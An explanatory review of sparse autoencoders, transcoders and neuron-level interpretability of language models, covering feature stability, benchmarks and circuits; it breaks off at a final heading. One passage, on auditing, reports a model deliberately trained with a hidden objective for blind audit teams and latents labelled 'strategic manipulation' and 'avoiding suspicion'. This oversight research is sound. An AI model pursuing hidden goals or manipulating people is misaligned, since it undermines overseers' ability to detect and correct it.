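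Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say that even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A graph can miss important computation in the error terms, which nobody can interpret, or in the formation of attention patterns, which the method treats as fixed. It can also show a chain of effects that occurs in the transcoder but not in the original model.

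Other researchers can now do similar work on open models. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen-3 models using transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer.

### Open collections and uses in 2026

The largest recent collections of SAEs are Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope (compared in the section on training). McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on conversations, for use with the chat versions of the models. Transcoders are also available for Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 3 models, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), which uses all of these, describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". If that is right, some of transcoders' successes are evidence for using the model's neurons as units of analysis,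 because the transcoder has largely found them again.

The Qwen team uses its SAEs to improve models as well as to study them. In one case, a model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer was entirely in English. *Qwen-Scope* also describes penalising such latents during fine-tuning to make a model less likely to switch languages. To reduce endless repetition, which is otherwise rare, the team steers a model with latents related to repetition to produce examples of it. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to avoid it. These uses require only that a latent affects the behaviour, so a latent that mixes several features could be good enough.

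Google DeepMind reports that researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucinations and to identify secrets stored in a model. But its interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

Anthropic uses SAEs to look for hidden problems in models. To test how well such audits can work, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it. Their methods included SAEs, analysis of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour, so we can't tell from this result how much the SAEs contributed.

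In 2026, auditors used SAEs to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, they decomposed activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used gradients to estimate which latents contributed most to a given action. They also used two other methods for reading activations, one of which describes them in ordinary language.

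An SAE gives a separate code for every token, so auditors need some way to narrow the search. With 300 active latents per token, a 1,000-token conversation would give 300,000 activations to examine, and many would concern grammar or wording. Auditors also need to interpret the labels carefully. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception and the pursuit of power in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they point out that a model can represent lying without being about to lie. A latent for deception might be active because the model is reading a story about a liar.

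## Tests of sparse autoencoder latents against each other and against simpler methods

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the units that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too, and a wider SAE should keep them and add more. Latents from an untrained network should look worse than latents from a trained one. Using latents should also give better results than using simpler methods. Each of these expectations has failed in at least one published test, although later work has narrowed some of the failures.

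### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because the latents of an SAE have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the reading vectors and once for the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

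Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The proportion of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Latents that appeared in more SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but some unshared latents also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to something else.

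Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and those with more active latents, and it grew with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, which may explain why they found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

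A reply came from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who asked how much the unshared latents matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar direction, and on average about 75% did. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the design:

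| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most reproducible design therefore gave the worst reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the TopK SAEs, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

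So two runs probably agree on most of what matters for prediction, but they don't give the same list of units. About 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more training doesn't fix this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which varied the amount of training data, likewise concludes that SAEs can behave similarly without having the same latents.

One explanation is that the runs find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs also lay in similar subspaces. However, these subspaces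 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's, compared with 80% for stable latents, and agreement on such a large region is much less informative than agreement on a plane.

### Splitting features in wider dictionaries

Widening an SAE often splits one latent into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Wider SAEs may be showing the same structure in more detail.

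In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any SAE width gives a complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. They used SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if the smaller SAE lacked what it represents, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, which is then added twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these when compared with an SAE half its width, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore missing information, as well as describing some things too coarsely.

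Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which does not fit the microscope picture. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. The nine contain no new information, but a sparsity penalty favours them.

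The researchers then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

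This shows that the latents of a wide SAE have common components, but not whether the network uses the latents or the components. In the toy models of superposition, a network with too few dimensions put features that often occur together close to each other. A language model with a single feature for Einstein might therefore place it near its features for scientists and Germany, and a meta-SAE would find the same components. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance of the latents' directions, and the rest could be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Shi and colleagues point out that the test used only the dictionary's weights, not the network's activations or interventions on the network.

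There is better evidence that splitting can occur when there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, with data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. The natural description would have two latents, one for each cluster, but a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower loss (reconstruction error combined with a sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents. A lower loss or a longer list of specific latents therefore doesn't show that a wider SAE is closer to the network's own units. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose the one that works best for their task.

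SAEs trained with different seeds can learn similar latents at one width and still differ from SAEs of another width. To check the effect of the seed, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents and different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of them. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained token vectors and output matrix but randomised everything else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred,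 even if the same token had occurred before.

A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new texts activated that latent. The scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially for the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

As an explanation, Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network largely preserves the sparse structure of text because it still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE could then find latents for single tokens, which are easy to describe. To check this, they measured the variety of tokens that activated each latent. This variety increased in later layers of the trained model, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not increase. The latents therefore differed in kind, but the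 automatic scores did not reflect this.

Description scores do not reliably separate trained from random networks, but other measures do so clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions still scored well. Shi and colleagues report an even larger difference for a transformer trained on chess games, where the correct position of every piece is known. Karvonen and colleagues could reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85 using latents from the trained network, compared with 0.01 using latents from a random network. Linear probes on the trained network's activations scored 0.98, so the SAE had found information about the board but had missed some of it.

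### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the training of the SAE instead. Some of their SAEs had random dictionary directions that never changed. Others had random reading vectors that never changed, so that training could adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. In a milder version, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If high scores require learned directions, ordinary SAEs should do much better than these. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they did not:

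| Measure | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These restrictions still leave a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in new, learned components. That is a large share in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosine similarities of about 0.02. The parts of the SAE that were not frozen also trained as usual.

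Some tests do favour ordinary SAEs. When a probe could use five latents instead of one, restricted SAEs scored 3% to 8% lower than ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name. Editing a few latents changed its answer much more reliably with a trained dictionary than with a random one. But a high score for descriptions or single-latent detection is evidence that an SAE has found a network's features only if a restricted SAE scores clearly lower.

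### Controlling for false latents

An SAE has so many latents that some will correlate with any property by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a method from statistics to control for this. The test used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M.

For each latent, the method creates an artificial copy called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but they carry no extra information about the labels. The method then trains a classifier on all 1,024 latents and copies and compares each latent's weight with its copy's. An irrelevant latent should have the smaller weight about as often as the larger one. The number of copies that outweigh their latents by a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents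 outweigh their copies by that margin. Enkhbayar set the margin so that at most about 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries, and 129 latents passed.

The other 75% could include real latents that are unrelated to whether a review is positive, such as latents for French text or the names of actors, and latents whose effect the sample is too small to show. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 75% are noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. The guarantee is also approximate, because the copies come from a Gaussian model and sparse latents are far from Gaussian. The method can still protect researchers who search thousands of latents for those related to a particular task. It tests whether a latent predicts a label, and researchers would need a separate intervention to find out whether the model uses that latent.

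### What the reconstruction leaves out

Widening an SAE reduces its reconstruction error more and more slowly. In the SAEs for GPT-2 small that Leask and colleagues studied, the narrowest had one latent per dimension and recovered 91.5% of the loss, measured against setting the activations to zero. The widest had 128 times as many latents and recovered 98%. (Gao and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4, in terms of lost training compute, gives a less flattering picture of such percentages.)

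In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels and colleagues studied the part that is left over. According to Shi and colleagues, they fitted this formula to the share of variance that SAEs with n latents fail to explain in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

That gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million and 19% for an unlimited number. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond existing SAEs.

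The researchers then tried to predict the error from the activation vector with a linear map. If the error comes from features the SAE lacks, and those features lie in directions nearly orthogonal to the ones it has found, a linear map should be able to pick out the missing part of the activation. Errors that come from the encoder's thresholds depend nonlinearly on the activation, so a linear map can't predict them as well.

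The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error's coordinates, averaged over coordinates, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. As the SAEs got wider, the predictable part of the error shrank, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. The unpredictable part was also harder for a new SAE to learn. Both parts raised the language model's loss in proportion to their size.

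The results suggest that widening an SAE fills in missing features but does not reduce another kind of error. The division isn't exact, because shrinkage can look like missing features. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation vector x would have an error of 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly, although no feature is missing.

Some features may be too rare to find at any practical width. Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the 13 million features then found in Claude included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that Claude also has information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, most of them active on very little text.

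The share of variance explained also doesn't measure how important the missing part is. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split each concept's vector into a small part, chosen for its effect on which words the model is likely to produce, and a remainder. The small part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping it between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. An SAE that misses 20% of the variance could therefore have lost something essential or almost nothing. The loss was serious in one study of circuits made of latents, where removing the reconstruction errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits' behaviour.

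### Detecting and steering known concepts

Even an incomplete dictionary with arbitrary units could be useful, for example to detect harmful requests to a model. The usual way to detect such a concept is with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. SAE latents might have an advantage when labels are scarce, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in the data.

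Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes on SAE latents in four difficult situations: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Shi and colleagues report that these probes won on some datasets but did worse than logistic regression on average in all four situations. Adding them to a set of other probes from which a researcher could choose the best did not consistently help either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results on practical uses of SAEs in 2025 and has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

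AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), compares methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, several supervised methods beat SAE latents. One of them, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

For steering, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean, which stays low if any rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.2, for instance, give only 0.5. The average scores were:

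| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Training a single direction to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

Part of the gap seems to come from choosing the wrong latents. AxBench picked them by their automatic labels, and a label based on what activates a latent may be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose the latents. SAE steering then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. This result supports the dictionary's directions more than the method as a whole, because choosing the latents required the same kind of labels as the supervised methods.

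SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. SAEs scored higher than neurons, PCA directions and coordinates of the residual stream on detecting concepts with a few units and on automatic descriptions. No SAE was best overall, though the Matryoshka design led on five of the eight measures. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and descriptions for every design, but made absorption worse for all except Matryoshka.

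Some of those measures are unreliable. In a 2026 audit that Shi and colleagues summarise, Chanin examined one that tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. On synthetic data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs ranked above an ideal dictionary with the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 true features. Chanin advises against using this measure and one other. Measures of how well a few latents detect a concept gave much more consistent results.

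### Searching for unknown concepts

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use of SAEs. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE is trained without labels and produces a list of candidate concepts, some of which nobody would have thought to look for. A researcher can then collect labelled examples of one of these concepts and train a probe for it.

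The comparisons with probes don't refute this, because they all start with a named concept. But there is less evidence for the reply than for the negative results. Templeton and colleagues presented selected successes, such as latents for deception and for security flaws in code, and did not measure how well these latents detect what their labels describe. Shi and colleagues note that no one has yet measured the benefit of finding concepts that weren't specified in advance. A fair test would be to hide something in a model and compare how often teams find it with and without SAEs.

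The earlier problems also matter more when SAEs are used for discovery. Someone who only needs a latent that detects French has little reason to care that another SAE would have a different set of latents, but an auditor searching for anything suspicious could miss a latent that is absent from one run. Searching only one of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained would have missed many interpretable latents in the others. More reassuringly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents that appear in only some runs have small effects. An auditor can reduce the risk by searching several SAEs, or by building one from the latents that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built such an SAE and, after brief retraining, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

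### Features that form a circle

Engels and colleagues found representations that are poorly described as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. They grouped SAE latents with similar dictionary directions and looked at the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in their natural order.

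Placing the days of the week on a circle would be a sensible way to do arithmetic with them, because adding two days becomes a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do better, and in these models Engels and colleagues replaced only the circular part of an activation with its value from another question. This had most of the effect of replacing the layer's whole activation. The circle therefore carries the information needed for the answer, although the experiment doesn't show that the models compute the answer by rotation.

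The circle may instead consist of ordinary features. Shi and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues, who obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into too few dimensions. The months could then be twelve features in superposition that lie next to each other because they occur in similar contexts.

For an SAE, much depends on whether the model uses the points between the days. If it uses only seven points, seven latents can represent them exactly. Now suppose that the whole circle is in use, with a radius of 1, and that one latent is active at a time. With n latents spaced evenly around the circle, a point halfway between two neighbours is at an angle of 180/n degrees from each. The squared error there is

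sin²(180°/n).

| Latents | Largest squared error |
|---|---|
| 7 | 19% |
| 14 | 5% |
| 28 | 1.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents reduces the error to about a quarter, and no number is correct. A wider SAE will therefore keep splitting the circle into shorter arcs, although the network has only one two-dimensional feature. If all parts of the circle are equally common, the arcs can also start at any point, so two seeds can give different latents in the same plane. Feature splitting and seed instability would both occur even if training worked perfectly.

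Four latents, pointing in both directions along two axes, would reconstruct the circle exactly with at most two active at a time. But none of the four would correspond to a day, and any rotation of the axes would work equally well. One-dimensional latents can represent the feature as many narrow pieces or a few arbitrary axes, and in either case researchers have to find the whole group to understand it. There is some evidence that SAEs produce the narrow pieces. Shi and colleagues describe tests of five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B in which reconstructing a curved feature well took far more latents than the feature's space had dimensions.

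### One direction with four effects

A circle can still be linear in the sense that matters most to Olah, because the points on it can scale with strength and add to other features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the ideas of scaling and adding.

Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, trained a single steering vector for four unrelated tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Adding the vector to a model's activations at each of four strengths produced a different one of the four behaviours, without the other three. If strength only represented how much of a feature is present, changing it should have produced more or less of one behaviour.

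In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task. If adding directions combined features, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

It isn't hard to see how a network could respond in this way. Let s be the strength along a direction. A later layer can combine three neurons into

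ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3),

which is 1 at s = 2 and 0 at s = 4. Another neuron, ReLU(s − 3), is 0 at s = 2 and 1 at s = 4. The two outputs can lead to completely different behaviours. Hewitt's companion note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, makes the general point that a vector added at one layer changes the input of every later layer. Those layers then compute new outputs through their nonlinearities and normalization, so the total change need not be proportional to the vector.

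One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt used gradient descent to find directions with this behaviour and the model may never produce them itself. The model's own features could still add and scale within the range of strengths that occur on real text. Hewitt answers that SAE directions and averages of activations are no more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

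The objection has some merit, because finding an exception by searching for one gives little evidence of how common exceptions are. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But the experiments do rule out the general argument, which many SAE studies rely on, that a direction must have one meaning because the architecture adds vectors together. Researchers have to show separately for each latent that its direction has one meaning.

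This gives more reason to doubt experiments that steer latents far outside their normal range, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. A better test would vary a latent within its usual range and test pairs of latents together before assuming that their effects add.

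## Measurements of how interpretable neurons are without a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's latents depend on its random seed, width and sparsity penalty, because they come from a second round of training. A model has only one set of neurons, which doesn't depend on these choices, and their basis is privileged. If people could understand most neurons, neurons would be the obvious units to study. By 2023 most researchers had concluded that people could not, but several studies from 2026 dispute this.

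### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched language models for more than 100 features using sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use only a few neurons, sometimes only one. Such a probe has little capacity to memorise chance patterns, so if it detects a feature, the model probably represents that feature in those neurons. One neuron seemed to respond only to French text, while another responded to six unrelated phrases.

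In the same year, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons and then predict their activations from the descriptions. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The human rater in the study by Bricken and colleagues could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron. Shone and Dunlap list other problems with interpreting neurons: automatic descriptions changed with the dataset used to produce them, the representation of a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

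Most of this work evaluated a neuron by the inputs that activate it. But a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have one consistent effect, and the newer studies focus more on effects.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually built detailed circuits from SAE or transcoder latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B with a subject-verb agreement task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

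They ranked all the units by their estimated effect on m, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set every other unit to its average value over a dataset. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the value for the intact model and m_none the value with every unit at its average. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 95%. They also did the reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and keeping the rest. The same formula should then give zero, because otherwise the model has another way to choose the verb.

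Two changes to earlier methods made a large difference. One was the choice of units to compare with SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to be good units. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about a hundredth of the size.

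Arora and colleagues also changed how they ranked neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's gradient over several steps between its activations on two sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They instead used RelP, which needs only one gradient. RelP treats the attention patterns, the divisor in each normalization layer and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, so the model becomes linear around the current input. A neuron's score is the gradient of m multiplied by the difference between the neuron's two activations. The researchers used this simplified model only to rank the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

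With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, similar to the number of SAE latents required. The SAE circuits had an advantage, since they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit. But choosing between two verb forms in sentences built from a template is an easy task, and a circuit can be small without its neurons being understandable.

The researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. From 257 neurons with high scores, the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", which match those Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.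 Steering any group except the one for the concept of a state changed the model's top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, scaling a single neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

The neurons that the researchers picked out clearly do what their descriptions suggest. However, the other 234 neurons also had high scores, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because a circuit for the grammatical task needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

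### The cat and car evidence again

Cammarata goes further and argues that the original evidence for superposition in image models was wrong. Besides the neuron for cats and cars, *Zoom In* described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

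The late layers of InceptionV1 had also seemed hopeless, and almost no neurons in the last one were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original network mixed unrelated features because it had too few neurons.

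Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range in size. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This result is less decisive than the retraining because a coarse car neuron is compatible with both views. The toy models of superposition also merged features that often occurred together when the models had very little capacity.

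Which features share a neuron is more informative. Superposition works best when features that share a neuron rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere. Cammarata finds mostly the opposite. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that appear polysemantic. The weakness of this evidence is that people are good at finding links between things after the fact. A blind comparison with pairs of concepts taken from different neurons would show how often raters see a relation where there is none.

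For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of a gated neuron as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Larger models, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

As Cammarata points out, these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, one neuron's strong activations are on text about the Titanic, but its weak ones also include text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because the analysis tool used only the preceding text, when the next word was "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

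Counting poles instead of neurons also hides one form of superposition. The most common arrangement in the toy models was a pair of features in opposite directions along one dimension. If a neuron responded to French with positive activations and to tax law with negative ones, it would count as two interpretable poles, although it stores two features in one dimension. A layer of n neurons has 2n poles, so it could hold twice as many features as neurons and every pole could still look interpretable. This matters little in practice, because a researcher can treat each pole as a unit. But the 90% estimate is only evidence that the poles are interpretable, and doesn't show that there is no superposition.

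### Strong and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested some of these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

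They then traced which components caused a neuron to activate and which later components used its output. They call a group of activations with similar causes and effects a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Identifying modes is less subjective than judging whether two texts have the same topic, though a researcher still has to decide how similar the causes and effects of two activations must be to count as the same mode.

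AI agents also ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would be active in a text with 95% accuracy, when the alternatives were random texts.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
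- The descriptions let a model write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because a description that is much too broad can still separate a neuron's texts from random ones, just as broad explanations of SAE latents can get high scores. The 73% is better evidence because it depends on what the neuron does in the model, token by token.

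All of these results come from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many of the most active neurons it must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

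| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. This is consistent with the claim that each neuron has one function, because a model could use hundreds of thousands of such neurons at once. But a full explanation of one prediction would be extremely long, and would get longer as models grow. Explanations of a specific behaviour can be much shorter, as with the circuits of 200 neurons, because they leave out everything that doesn't affect that behaviour.

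The study also found that the headline figure of Tigges and colleagues somewhat understates how many neurons the model needs. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. If we count the shared expert's neurons too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If we instead rank all the neurons together, the model needs 12%.

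Expert neurons may look interpretable partly because of the router. The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron in that expert can look selective even if it does little to distinguish among the tokens it receives. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Tigges and colleagues' model might be different, since its router depends much less on which token it is processing.

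### What the weak activations might contain

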